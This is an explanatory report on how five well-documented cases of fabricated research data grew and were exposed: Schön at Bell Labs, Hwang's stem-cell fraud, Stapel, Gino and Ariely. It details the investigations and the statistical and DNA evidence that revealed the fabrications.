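# How major cases of fabricated research data grew and were exposed

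## What fabrication is and how the five cases ran

Research fabrication is inventing data or results and reporting them as real. Universities and funders class it as research misconduct, together with plagiarism and falsification. Falsification is changing or leaving out real data, or manipulating materials or procedures, so that the record misstates what the study found. People often call both of them fabrication, and the difference seldom decides a case. It matters for detection, though, because someone may be able to compare altered data with the original, whereas invented data has no original to compare.

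Five cases since 2000 are unusually well documented. They concern the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, the stem cell researcher Hwang Woo-suk, the social psychologist Diederik Stapel and the behavioural scientists Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely. Gino and Ariely deny fabricating data, and no court has ruled on whether either did. In their cases especially, evidence can show that data are false without showing who falsified them.

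Stapel committed both kinds of misconduct. He gave students data sets from school experiments that had never taken place, and when he did run an experiment, he manipulated the results, according to *Dutch 'Lord of the Data' Forged Dozens of Studies* (2011), a news account of the first official findings against him.

### Honest error and questionable practice

A mislabelled column can put the same wrong number into print as a lie, so the law distinguishes error from misconduct by the researcher's state of mind. In the United States, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the federal health department's rule for research it funds, has applied in full since 1 January 2026. Its definition of misconduct excludes "honest error or differences of opinion" (quoted in Report on Research Compliance, 2024). A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher acted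 intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Under the new definitions, as given in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, a researcher acts intentionally by aiming at the act, knowingly by being aware of it, and recklessly by going ahead "with indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

The rule does not define honest error. HHS proposed a definition but dropped it after commenters objected that it did not make the regulation clearer. Investigators therefore have to infer the state of mind from the pattern of mistakes. They look at whether mistakes recur. Schön told his investigators that he could have swapped whole data sets between papers by honest mistake. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, answered that recurring mistakes suggest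 a deeper problem, and that Schön had "at a minimum" shown reckless disregard for data. Investigators also look at whether the mistakes favor the hypothesis. Accidental errors should help and hurt it about equally often, whereas tampering should mostly help it.

A questionable research practice, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, biases results but falls short of fabrication. Every number in the paper may be real. Suppose a treatment does nothing and a researcher measures five independent outcomes, testing each at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If the paper mentions only that outcome, readers will take the error rate to be 5 per cent. Unlike honest errors, these practices bias results in the direction the researcher hopes for, and many who use them believe they are following normal practice.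 The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, which examined Stapel's work, found a good deal of this alongside the fraud and called it "sloppy science" in their joint final report, *Falende wetenschap* (2012).

### From observation to print

A result normally begins with one person, often a junior one, who runs the experiment and stores the raw data, the first record of an observation before anyone cleans, merges or edits it. That person or a colleague then discards spoiled trials, joins files and computes the statistics. Co-authors argue over tables and figures and revise the draft. An editor sends the manuscript to a few referees, outside specialists who judge whether the claims are reasonable and whether the text gives enough detail for others to question them. The referees receive a finished account, and even a journal that asks for data usually gets the cleaned file. As a result, only one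 author may know a number's provenance, the documented path from the printed value back to the observation or run that produced it.

Schön made the devices, took the measurements and processed the data alone, apart from starting materials and some minor exceptions. Beasley and colleagues found that no co-author had witnessed any of the most significant results. Nor do referees see it as their job to provide the missing check. Donald Levy, a journal editor, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith, because a paper becomes nearly impossible to evaluate once one admits the possibility of fraud (*Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, 2002).

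After publication, other scientists may attempt a replication, a repeat of the study. If they do not find the original result, the first result may have been false, but it may also have been a fluke, conditions may have differed, or the second team may have lacked some skill. When groups could not reproduce Schön's devices, physicists wondered for months whether the technique was simply hard to master. Malcolm Beasley, who chaired the investigation, said at its start that his committee would have to separate ordinary scientific criticism from claims of misconduct, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

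Retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. It is a judgement on the paper rather than on the researchers. Journals retract papers for honest error as well as fabrication, and they need not say in the notice who caused the problem.

Papers by AI research agents now reach print by the same path. These systems plan and run experiments and write up the results with little human help. A single agent may collect the data, clean it and write the paper, in which case nobody else sees the raw data unless a person opens the agent's files.

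### The five cases

The Bell Labs committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it ruled on, a count that differs from the number of papers later retracted. EBSCO's *Inquiry Reveals That Physicist Jan Hendrik Schön Faked His Research* lists eight retractions in *Science*, six in the *Physical Review* journals and four in *Applied Physics Letters*, or 18 in those journals alone. The work at issue appeared between 1998 and 2001, according to a news page catalogued under the unrelated title *Metalloporphyrin zeolite analogue demonstrates selective absorption of polar solvents*.

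The committees investigating Stapel reviewed all his publications. Levelt and his two fellow chairs counted 137, finding 55 fraudulent and serious evidence of fraud in another 10. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) gives 11 rather than 10 for the latter group, the earliest from 1996.

For Gino and Ariely, the count is based on retractions and the work of data sleuths, people outside the institution who examine published data or images for signs of manipulation. Here they are mainly Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons, behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada and sign their joint posts by first name. Journals have retracted four of Gino's papers. *Data Falsificada #5* (Joe, Leif and Uri, November 2026) presents evidence of altered data in a fifth, from 2011. Two of Ariely's papers have been retracted. He wrote one,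 a 2012 paper on honesty pledges, with Gino and three others, so it counts in both rows of the table. *Psychological Science* retracted the other, a 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination, on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

The "first effective alarm" in the table is the first warning that led to an investigation or a retraction, even if there were earlier warnings.

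| Researcher | Field | Years of affected papers | Papers found fabricated or retracted | First effective alarm | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schön | Condensed-matter physics | 1998–2001 | At least 18 retracted | Spring 2002: physicists inside and outside Bell Labs report matching curves | Dismissed 2002; lost his doctorate 2004 |
| Hwang | Cloning and stem cells | 2004–2005 | 2 retracted | June 2005: a former lab member contacts a television programme | Dismissed 2006; suspended prison sentence; runs a research centre in Abu Dhabi |
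| Stapel | Social psychology | 1996–2011 (confirmed from 2004) | 55 fraudulent; 10 or 11 more under serious suspicion | August 2011: three junior researchers go to their head of department | Dismissed 2011; gave back his doctorate |
| Gino | Behavioural science | 2011–2020 | 4 retracted; a fifth under suspicion | 2021: Data Colada's authors alert Harvard | Denies fabrication; lost tenure 2025; litigation continues |
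| Ariely | Behavioural economics | 2002 and 2012 | 2 retracted | August 2021: a Data Colada post on the 2012 paper | Denies fabrication; at Duke University |

Three of the five cases were still developing in 2026. In July the South Korean government revoked Hwang's 2004 science award for a second time, because a court had found procedural flaws in the first revocation, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't strips disgraced stem cell researcher of top science award* (2026). He became a citizen of the United Arab Emirates in April and has applied to regain his Korean nationality, according to the reporter Hwang Sun-jun's *Stem cell researcher Hwang seeks to regain Korean citizenship* (2026).

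In November a federal judge dismissed all eight of Gino's claims against Harvard. He stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, 2026). Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim is pending. Ariely says that the surviving records and his memory of the experiments are not enough to explain the anomalies in the 2002 data (Ynet, *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, 2026).

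### Three dates for each case

Measuring how long a fabrication ran requires the dates of the earliest suspect paper, the first documented private doubt, and public exposure.

Schön's fabrication began in 1998 and went on for about three years without recorded doubt. Bell Labs managers heard of problems in autumn 2001 but put them down to sloppiness and poor record-keeping, as their research director told Physics Today. The fabrication then continued under doubt for several months, until late spring 2002. Hwang's case was the fastest. His first suspect paper appeared in early 2004, the former lab member came forward in mid-2005, and the scandal was public by the end of that year.

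The date Stapel's fraud began depends on the standard of proof. Suspicion goes back to 1996, but the earliest publication in which the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees could confirm fraud dates from 2004, according to *Levelt*, a news item in Tilburg University's magazine *Univers*. His exposure is even harder to date. The three researchers who exposed him spoke up in late August 2011, and the university suspended him on 7 September, the anniversary that NPO Radio 1's *Terug naar Toen* (2026) marked. But the committees learned that the three had watched him for months beforehand, that three other young researchers had earlier complained to faculty administrators about irregular data sets, and that two professors had noticed data "too good to be true". None of the earlier reports led to further action.

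For Gino, the three dates are 2011, no later than 2021, and 2023. The first date was 2012 until the fifth paper came under suspicion. Harvard's inquiry took up most of the time between the last two. Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, recounts that he and his colleagues alerted the university, which investigated and put Gino on leave before they published.

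Ariely's two papers need separate timelines, because the 2012 paper became a public scandal in 2021 while the 2002 one still stood. Kyle Hyndman, who co-authored the later replication, received the data files for the 2002 paper by email in April 2006. He sent them to Data Colada in August 2023, and the blog published its analysis on 31 August 2026 (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2026, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*). The first dated sign of doubt therefore came 21 years after the paper, and the published analysis came three years after that. Hyndman may have had doubts sooner, but having the files since 2006 doesn't show that he did.

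The first gap, from the earliest suspect paper to the first doubt, depends on how believable the results were and who could see the raw data. Nobody is suppressing anything during this time, because nobody has doubts yet. The second gap begins when somebody suspects fabrication. Its length depends on what that person stands to lose by speaking, how much proof a complaint requires, and how the institution responds. A protected channel for complaints helps only in the second gap. Open data files might shorten the first, but they do nothing for a student who is afraid of her supervisor.

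Both gaps have a known error. Doubts that people kept to themselves leave no date, so the first recorded doubt is always later than the first actual one. This makes the first gap look too long and the second too short, most clearly in Stapel's case, where the second gap appears to be only a fortnight. People checking older work may also find an earlier suspect paper, which lengthens the first gap further.

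A long first gap also has legal consequences. Harvard generally limits misconduct investigations to the past six years, and three of Gino's four retracted papers were older than that when the allegations arrived. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that the university treated them as timely because she had cited them within that period, a decision she contests.

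### The cases nobody found

The evidence on how such cases grow and end comes from official investigations, confessions, informants' accounts, comparisons of data files, statistical checks, replications, citation studies, experiments on dishonesty and, more recently, tests of research agents. The human cases can teach us only about fabrications that someone has discovered. Martin Blume, then editor-in-chief of the American Physical Society, told Physics Today in 2002 that his journals received 6 to 12 accusations of misconduct a year and hardly ever a hint of fabricated data, "although we don't know what's not being caught".

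Undetected cases probably differ from the known ones. Schön reused curves that readers could match by overlaying them, and Stapel's investigators did not consider his inventions particularly sophisticated. Someone who invented modest results in a field that attracts little attention, generated new noise each time and kept a plausible raw data file would be much more likely to escape detection. Any average duration calculated from known cases also leaves out fabrications that are still running, such as one that began in 2002 and that nobody has yet doubted.

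## Schön: what the Bell Labs investigation found

Bell Labs was the research arm of Lucent Technologies, an American telecommunications equipment maker. Lucent had no legal obligation to publish anything about Schön, but in September 2002 it released the investigating committee's full 127-page report. Don Monroe, a physicist on the committee, recalls in blog posts collected under the title *2108 Physics Nobel* (2018) that some people had suspected a witch-hunt, but virtually nobody did after reading the documentation.

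### What Schön claimed

Schön worked with organic crystals, solids built from carbon-based molecules such as pentacene. Charge usually moves through them poorly. His colleague Christian Kloc grew unusually pure ones, and Schön reported making them into field-effect transistors, the kind of switch used in computer chips. In these transistors, a thin insulating layer separates the crystal from an electrode called the gate. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the crystal's surface, and that charge lets current flow between two other electrodes.

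A stronger field draws more charge to the surface, until the insulator breaks down. If the insulator has relative permittivity κ and withstands a field of up to E, the surface can hold at most n = ε₀κE/e electrons per unit area, where ε₀ is the permittivity of free space and e is the charge of one electron. Natelson (2018), in *Looking back on the Schön affair*, calculates this limit for silicon dioxide, the standard insulator. With κ = 3.9 and E = 10⁹ volts per metre, it is about 2 × 10¹³ electrons per square centimetre. Schön claimed more than ten times as many. He attributed this to aluminium oxide films that he deposited on a machine at the University of Konstanz, where he had done his doctoral work.

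Schön reported that this much charge at the surface turned poor conductors into superconductors, which carry current without resistance. He announced this result for carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule, in April 2000, then for pentacene and two similar crystals, and in March 2001 for polythiophene, a plastic. In between, he reported a laser made from an organic crystal. In October 2001 he and two colleagues described a transistor whose working part was a layer one molecule thick. In December they reported a version in which single molecules carried the current.

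*September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) explains that if the results had been real, organic materials might have replaced silicon chips, and transistors would have shrunk about as far as they can go. Tom Theis of IBM Research told CBS News that one of the devices would have been "absolutely revolutionary" if anyone had reproduced it (*Star Scientist Falls From The Heavens*).

Schön at first published at an ordinary pace. Natelson, then a junior researcher at Bell Labs, remembers about half a dozen papers in the first year and a half. Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* (2002) reported more than 60 since January 2000. Monroe, in a talk that MIT News covered in December 2003, spoke of some 100 papers in a few years and one every eight days in 2001, or about 45 that year. Goodstein's *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (2002) applies the eight-day rate to the whole period from 1998 to summer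 2001. That can't be right, since it would mean roughly 160 papers. Even the lower figures are extraordinary for someone who, as Natelson points out, had no technician, postdoc or student working for him.

### The matching noise

Managers at Bell Labs were uneasy well before anyone outside made an accusation. Management dated the first reports of sloppiness to autumn 2001, but internal emails and memos that the committee later received suggest they came slightly earlier. In *May 28, 2002* (2012), Monroe describes serious concern among managers from at least the summer of 2001. They urged Schön to help others reproduce his insulating films and told him that securing his existing results mattered more than new breakthroughs. Even so, several of them publicly praised the molecular transistor that autumn. Monroe does not believe that any of them knew the data were false, and thinks they persuaded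 themselves that the problems were mistakes and that the main results would hold up.

Rumours were also spreading outside Bell Labs. Leo Kouwenhoven, a physicist at Delft, told the university magazine Delta in *Finally, We've Caught Hendrik* that colleagues had formed an email group to share everything that seemed wrong with Schön's work. Other laboratories could not reproduce his results, but that did not show whether the work was honest.

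In April 2002 a few researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's papers on molecular transistors, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, contained strikingly similar curves, although the papers described different materials. When *Physics Today* published the figures that July, readers could see that the noise at both ends of the curves was the same in every wiggle. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same high-voltage tail in a third paper, on pentacene. He and Sohn later found two more sets of matching curves, which brought the total to six papers. Schön was the lead author of all six and the only author they had in common.

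Noise is the random scatter in a measurement, and it should differ each time. Suppose two independent traces have 50 points each, and the noise at every point is equally likely to take any of 10 levels. The traces match at a given point with probability 1/10, and at all 50 points with probability (1/10)⁵⁰, or 10⁻⁵⁰. In real noise, some levels are more common than others, which makes matches more likely. But even if two traces matched at each point half the time, the chance of a complete match would be 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Comparing every pair among 1,000 curves takes about 500,000 comparisons, and the chance of even one accidental complete match would still be below one in a billion.

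That rules out coincidence, but not every innocent explanation. A fault in the apparatus might produce the same wiggles in every trace, and physicists did suggest experimental artefacts at the time. An author might also send a journal the wrong file. Schön said he had done so, and *Science* published a corrected figure. In *May 24, 2002* (2012), Monroe grants that gross negligence could explain one such swap. He found other features much harder to explain. Some of the matching figures lacked curves that the others had, and some had axes that differed in sign or by a whole-number multiple, which sending the wrong file would not cause.

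Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002) reports that McEuen and Sohn took their findings to the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, Bell Labs management, Schön and his senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg. Kouwenhoven recalls receiving an email on 10 May headed "It is all over for Hendrik". Physicists were soon widely sharing copies of the overlaid graphs, and Lucent announced an outside committee before the end of the month. Monroe has wondered whether the inquiry would have gone the same way if the accusers had been less public.

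### How the committee worked

Malcolm Beasley of Stanford chaired a panel of five. One member, Herwig Kogelnik, worked at Bell Labs, and Monroe worked at Agere, a company that Lucent had recently spun off. Beasley defended the choice of insiders by saying they could explain the institution to the rest. Goodstein recounts that Bell Labs had no misconduct policy of its own, so the panel borrowed the federal one. That policy required a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the panel only had to find misconduct more likely than not.

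Allegations kept arriving, and the panel stopped accepting new ones on 20 June. By then they concerned 25 papers and 20 co-authors, and the panel chose 24 allegations to examine in detail. A few days later it received another, about work Schön had done as a doctoral student, but did not investigate it. The panel sent questionnaires to all the co-authors and interviewed Schön and the three who had worked with him most: Batlogg, Kloc and the chemist Zhenan Bao.

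The committee found misconduct in 16 allegations. It judged six others troubling but not compelling, Beasley and colleagues report, and two more had no clear connection to a publication. Delta reported the result as 16 fabricated papers out of 25, which confuses allegations with papers. A single allegation could cover several papers, and the same paper could appear in more than one allegation.

Schön no longer had his raw data, but electronic drafts of many papers survived, and their plotted figures still contained the numbers behind each curve. Schön had overlooked these numbers, which were the panel's best material. The members could use them to divide one curve by another or calculate a curve's slope, instead of judging by eye. But the numbers had been processed, so the panel could not tell from them what Schön had measured, if anything.

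### Three classes of evidence

The first class was substitution, in which one set of data represented several materials or devices. In the polythiophene paper, a figure showed how electrical resistance changed with temperature at four densities of surface charge. When the panel divided one of the curves for the two highest densities by 3.96, it matched the other at every point but one, according to Physics Today. That point lay below the temperature at which the plastic supposedly became superconducting. Natelson had built a research project on this paper without noticing the match. In print, one curve was shifted vertically from the other, so they looked like separate measurements. Schön accepted that the data were not valid but could not explain how they had arisen. Beasley and colleagues called this a "clear, unambiguous case of scientific misconduct".

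The second class was unrealistic precision. In a November 2000 paper in *Nature*, Schön and his co-authors plotted the resistance of carbon-60 against temperature for a range of gate voltages. The committee calculated the slope of those curves from point to point, which makes noise in real data easier to see because subtracting neighbouring points removes most of the trend. MRS Bulletin's *Independent Committee Finds Scientific Misconduct in Investigation of Bell Labs Researcher* (2002) describes the result as strikingly linear. Schön admitted that he had replaced the measurements above the superconducting transition with a mathematical function, telling the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

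An unpublished but widely read manuscript on the aluminium oxide films had a similar problem. Its distribution of the voltages at which the films broke down was almost perfectly smooth. Counts in a histogram vary at random by about the square root of their size, so a bar that should stand at 25 films will often be off by 5. Only a very large sample smooths this out, and the panel estimated that Schön would have needed 5,000 measurements. The distribution also fitted a bell curve closely, although physicists expected a different shape for this kind of failure.

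The third class was results that contradict known physics, and the molecular transistors were the clearest example. To switch a transistor off, the gate raises an energy barrier, and the number of electrons with enough energy to cross it falls exponentially. Cutting the current by a factor of 10 takes at least (kT/e) × ln 10 volts, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and e the electron's charge. At room temperature this is about 60 millivolts. Schön's devices needed far less. Their proportions were also wrong. A transistor's channel is normally about ten times as long as its insulating layer is thick, so that the gate controls the current, but in Schön's devices the insulator was more than ten times as thick as the channel was long.

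This third class is the hardest to use on its own as evidence of fabrication, because a real discovery can also contradict what physicists believe, and an honest experimenter can misread an instrument. The panel didn't have to rely on it alone. One of the papers with impossible transistors, the *Nature* paper of October 2001, also contained curves for two different molecules that matched down to the noise, with the vertical scale changed by a factor of two. According to MRS Bulletin, the panel classed those curves and the carbon-60 data as fabrication, and the impossible transistor characteristics as falsification.

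### The missing records and Schön's reply

The committee asked for notebooks, raw files and devices, but Schön could supply almost nothing. He had not kept proper laboratory records. He said he had deleted virtually all his raw data files because his old computer had too little memory. He had damaged some devices while measuring them, others had broken in transit, and he had thrown the rest away, so no working device survived. The machine in Konstanz also no longer produced films of the quality he had reported.

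Natelson was most shocked by the absence of notebooks. Natelson himself had filled about eight in 22 months at Bell Labs, although nobody ever asked to see them. Poor records don't prove fabrication, and many honest scientists would struggle to document old work. But Schön had almost no records, even for some of the most celebrated results in his field, so he couldn't answer the evidence from the figures.

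Bell Labs dismissed Schön on 25 September 2002, the day it released the report (Durrani, 2002, *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*). In a statement appended to the report, Schön admitted mistakes and said he deeply regretted them, but he disagreed with several of the findings. He insisted that all his papers were "based on experimental observations" and predicted that others would reproduce the results (Semiconductor Digest, *Bell physicist found responsible*). He told the panel that where he had altered or substituted data, he had done so to present an effect he had observed more convincingly.

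The panel could not disprove this. It had no raw data, devices or witnesses, so it declined to rule on whether any of the effects existed and left that question to other laboratories. In 2018, Natelson wrote that nobody had since found superconductivity or the quantum Hall effect, another of Schön's claims, in this family of crystals. The misconduct finding did not depend on whether the effects were real, because a curve drawn from an equation and published as a measurement is fabricated even if a real measurement would have looked much the same.

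The investigation also left most of Schön's published work unexamined. The allegations concerned less than a quarter of it, so the 16 findings are a minimum. Monroe considers all of his work suspect, which is a reasonable inference, but the committee did not establish it.

### What the co-authors owed

Monroe said in his 2003 talk that members of the committee suspected from the start that Schön had acted alone, but they still had to check. They confirmed that he had worked alone, down to preparing the figures. Monroe thought the lack of witnesses was significant, because anyone else with such striking results "would have pulled in the janitor" to look. The committee cleared every co-author of misconduct and concluded that Schön had acted without their knowledge.

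Kloc supplied crystals and Bao supplied molecules, and in such collaborations the suppliers of materials often never see the measurements. Kloc told Physics Today that he had watched Schön taking measurements and working long hours in the laboratory. This is compatible with the committee's finding that no colleague witnessed the most important results, because a visitor who sees a scientist using an instrument learns very little about the curve he later publishes.

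The panel separately considered whether Schön's co-authors had been careful enough. It found no accepted standard for judging this, so it drew up a minimal set of principles for its own use. It rejected the idea that every author is responsible for the whole of a joint paper, and instead considered each person's expertise, seniority and part in the work. By these principles, the panel found that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities, but "in one case questions remain" that its members felt unqualified to resolve.

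That case was Batlogg, who had recruited Schön, put his own considerable reputation behind the results and presented them at conferences. The committee accepted that he acted properly once others brought him explicit concerns, but asked whether such extraordinary results should have led him to insist on exceptional checks much earlier. The Bell Labs files included strong questions from Batlogg about at least one document, Schön's account of improving the insulating film. There are limits to how much he can be blamed, however, because he had moved to a post in Zurich by September 2000, before many of the papers appeared, and was not an author of some of them, including the *Nature* paper on the molecular transistor.

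Batlogg first commented publicly to a German magazine, saying that a passenger is not at fault when the driver runs a red light. Physicists reacted angrily. Sohn replied that Schön was a learner driver and Batlogg the licensed one. But in October 2002 Batlogg told reporters by email that he accepted a co-author's responsibility for the validity of the data. He said he had asked Schön for additional data and experimental details at the time, and that this had not been enough.

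Goodstein worried about overcorrecting. He argued that scientists collaborate because each can do something the others cannot, and that collaborations would fall apart if they all had to look over one another's shoulders. Kouwenhoven more modestly suggested that people at Bell Labs could have walked in whenever Schön was supposedly running an experiment. Watching a superconducting transition would have taken one afternoon and tested the claim directly, whereas Schön could answer requests for more data by inventing it.

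Bell Labs responded by requiring researchers to archive their computer files, strike out changes rather than overwrite them, and post manuscripts internally for technical comment before publication. The American Physical Society issued guidelines on the responsibilities of co-authors. Natelson thinks it is better to have them in writing but is unsure whether they would have made any difference to Schön.

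## Hwang: what the Seoul National University investigation found

The Bell Labs panel had no devices to test, so it could not rule on whether Schön's effects existed. When Seoul National University investigated Hwang three years later, his laboratory still held frozen cells, so investigators could compare the cells' DNA with that of the people they supposedly came from. The committee worked from 15 December 2005 to 9 January 2006, according to the university's notices, and concluded that none of Hwang's human stem cell lines came from a clone.

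### What the two papers claimed

An embryonic stem cell line is a culture of cells grown from an early embryo that keeps dividing and can turn into any tissue of the body. Doctors hoped to use such cells to replace damaged tissue, but a patient's immune system may reject cells with someone else's DNA. Somatic cell nuclear transfer, the cloning method used to create Dolly the sheep, offered a way to avoid this rejection. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes how a researcher removes the chromosomes from an unfertilised egg, fuses the egg with a body cell from the patient, and uses electric pulses or chemicals to start it developing. If the egg grows into a blastocyst, a hollow ball of cells a few days old, the researcher can take out the inner cells and try to culture them.

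In February 2004 Hwang and his colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used 242 eggs to clone 30 human embryos and had grown a stem cell line, NT-1, from one of them. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells* points out that the egg and the body cell for this line came from the same woman. The line could therefore have come from parthenogenesis instead, in which an egg starts developing without being fertilised. Hwang's team admitted that they could not completely exclude this, but they presented DNA evidence that made it seem less likely.

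The second paper, published online in May 2005, appeared to remove the doubt. It described 11 lines matched to patients of both sexes and various ages. A line that matches a male patient can't have come from a woman's egg alone. The team also reported needing 185 eggs, about 17 per line instead of 242, which made the method look practical as a treatment.

*Rise and fall* (Cyranoski, 2006) reports that other groups had not repeated the 2004 result, but scientists thought this was because those groups lacked Hwang's supply of eggs or his skilled technicians. Visitors to the laboratory were impressed. *Making matters of fraud* (Park, 2020) describes one room where researchers extracted about 600 animal eggs a day and another with a dozen workstations for replacing the eggs' nuclei. Visitors did not see the separate, secure rooms that held the human cells, so they had to infer the human work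 from the animal work.

### How DNA shows where a line came from

DNA fingerprinting compares markers, places in the genome where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Everyone has two copies of each marker, one from each parent, and the laboratory plots their lengths as peaks on a trace. If two unrelated people had a 1 in 10 chance of having the same pair of lengths at each marker, their chance of matching at 16 independent markers would be 10⁻¹⁶. A full match therefore means that the two samples came from the same person, from identical twins, or from a clone and its donor.

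Most DNA is in the cell's nucleus, but mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy, have a little of their own. A cloned embryo gets nearly all its mitochondria from the egg. Testing both kinds of DNA can therefore distinguish the possible origins of a line:

| Origin of the line | DNA in the nucleus | Mitochondrial DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned from a patient | Matches the patient at every marker | Matches the egg donor |
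| Embryo from ordinary fertilisation | Half from each parent; does not match the patient | Matches the mother |
| Parthenogenesis | Only versions the egg donor has, and at some markers only one of her two | Matches the egg donor |

The test works only if one sample really comes from the patient and the other from a stem cell line. Splitting one patient's cells between two tubes and labeling one tube "stem cells" would also produce a perfect match.

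A former member of Hwang's group described this trick to investigators at the University of Pittsburgh, where Hwang's American co-author Gerald Schatten worked. The university's *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006) records his testimony that, for most of the lines, the paired tubes he received for DNA extraction were duplicates from a single source, probably the patient. The investigators also heard that some published pairs of traces matched even in their background noise. As with Schön's transistors, two separate samples would not produce identical noise.

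### What the committee found

The Seoul committee released its findings in stages, announcing on 23 December that the data for all 11 lines in the 2005 paper came from just two. McCook, in *Hwang faked results, says panel*, reports what the committee learned about the other nine. Contamination had reportedly destroyed four in January 2005, nobody had confirmed three as stem cell lines before the team submitted the paper, and there were no records of the last two. The committee ruled out a simple mistake and called the data "a fabrication of research results" (quoted in Science Chronicle, 2015).

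According to the Pittsburgh witness, severe contamination occurred on 9 January, and the team threw out four cell lines the next day. It derived six more between February and the end of March, but *Science* received the paper describing 11 lines on 15 March. He did not think there had been time to grow and test the replacements.

Hwang insisted that the remaining two lines were genuine. The committee sent samples from his laboratory to three independent organisations for DNA testing, and on 29 December it reported that neither line matched its patient. *Korean sleuths bring bad news for Hwang* (Cyranoski, 2005) reports that both matched embryos from ordinary in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The committee also examined six further lines, which Hwang had offered as proof that he had since succeeded, and found no evidence that any was patient-specific.

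The photographs followed the same pattern as the DNA. The Pittsburgh witness testified that the pictures of the other lines showed cells from lines 2 and 3, the two that Hwang later defended, and that this was done "at Hwang's insistence". The team also claimed to have tested whether its cells could form different tissues. One such test is to inject the cells into a mouse and look for a teratoma, a tumour of mixed tissue. The witness said the team did this for only two lines.

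The committee's final report, on 10 January 2006, found fabrication in the 2004 paper as well. The NT-1 cells did not match the woman the paper named as donor A, although the published DNA fingerprints showed a perfect match. Photographs in the paper showed cells from MizMedi, a Seoul fertility hospital that worked with Hwang. In extracts printed in Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*, the committee adds that the team counted the first small colony of cells as an established line and kept no record of further tests to confirm it.

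The 2005 paper also gave a false egg count of 185, when the laboratory's own records showed that the work had used at least 273. Even if the 11 lines had existed, the method would have been much less efficient than the team claimed. In all, Hwang's team had received 2,061 eggs from 129 women at four hospitals, BioWorld reported.

*Science* retracted both papers within days, without waiting for all the authors to agree. *Science retracts cloning articles* (2006) quotes the journal's editors, who cited the committee's finding that "a significant amount of the data presented in both papers is fabricated".

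### What survived

Hwang's cloned dog was real. His team had announced Snuppy, an Afghan hound, in *Nature* in August 2005, and both the committee and the journal commissioned tests. Oransky, in *All Hwang human cloning work fraudulent*, explains how Elaine Ostrander and Heidi Parker of the US National Human Genome Research Institute tested the dogs for *Nature* and ruled out other explanations. Snuppy matched Tai, the dog that supplied the body cell, at all 16 nuclear markers. The dogs had two different versions of half of those markers, so they were unlikely to be just inbred relatives. Their mitochondrial DNA differed in 12 places, but it would have been identical if both samples had been Tai's blood.

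The committee believed that NT-1 came from an egg that still had its own chromosomes and had fused with a polar body, a tiny cell that carries surplus chromosomes out of an egg. This would be parthenogenesis, but the markers left room for doubt. Alzforum's *Human Cloning Debacle Explained* reports that 32 of the 40 markers still had two different versions, which seems a lot for an embryo with only one parent.

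Cells from a clone and cells produced by parthenogenesis can be told apart by where the two copies of each chromosome differ. A clone has the same differences as its donor along the whole length of each chromosome. In a common form of parthenogenesis, the egg keeps a set of chromosome copies that it would normally shed. These copies are identical near the centromere, the point where they join, but can differ further out because chromosomes swap segments while the egg is forming. In 2007, Kim, Ng and colleagues compared single-letter differences across the whole genome and found the parthenogenetic pattern in NT-1, as they reported in *Recombination signatures distinguish embryonic stem cells derived by parthenogenesis*.

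Hwang's team had therefore made the first known human stem cell line from an unfertilised egg and published it as something else. George Daley, who led the 2007 study, called it "an unfortunate irony that they didn't know what they had" (Callaway, 2007, *Korean stem cells unmasked*). *Telomere elongation in parthenogenetic stem cells* notes that other researchers eventually derived human stem cells by nuclear transfer, but Hwang's 2004 and 2005 data were still fabricated.

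### How the exposure unfolded

The first public doubts were about where the eggs came from. In May 2004 *Nature* reported that junior members of the laboratory had apparently donated some of them, which raised the question of whether they had been free to refuse. Hwang denied any wrongdoing. The committee later found that his team had circulated egg donation consent forms among its female technicians in May 2003, and that he had accompanied a student to the hospital.

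The investigation of the data began in June 2005, when a former member of the laboratory emailed PD Notebook, an investigative programme on the Korean broadcaster MBC. He doubted the new paper because of what he had seen during the work on the first. The producer Han Hak-soo and his team obtained samples of five of the lines from Hwang, together with patient tissue, and sent them to an independent laboratory. One line did not match its patient, according to *Nature*'s *Timeline of A Controversy* (2006). Contamination could have caused a single mismatch, so the result justified further testing but did not prove fabrication.

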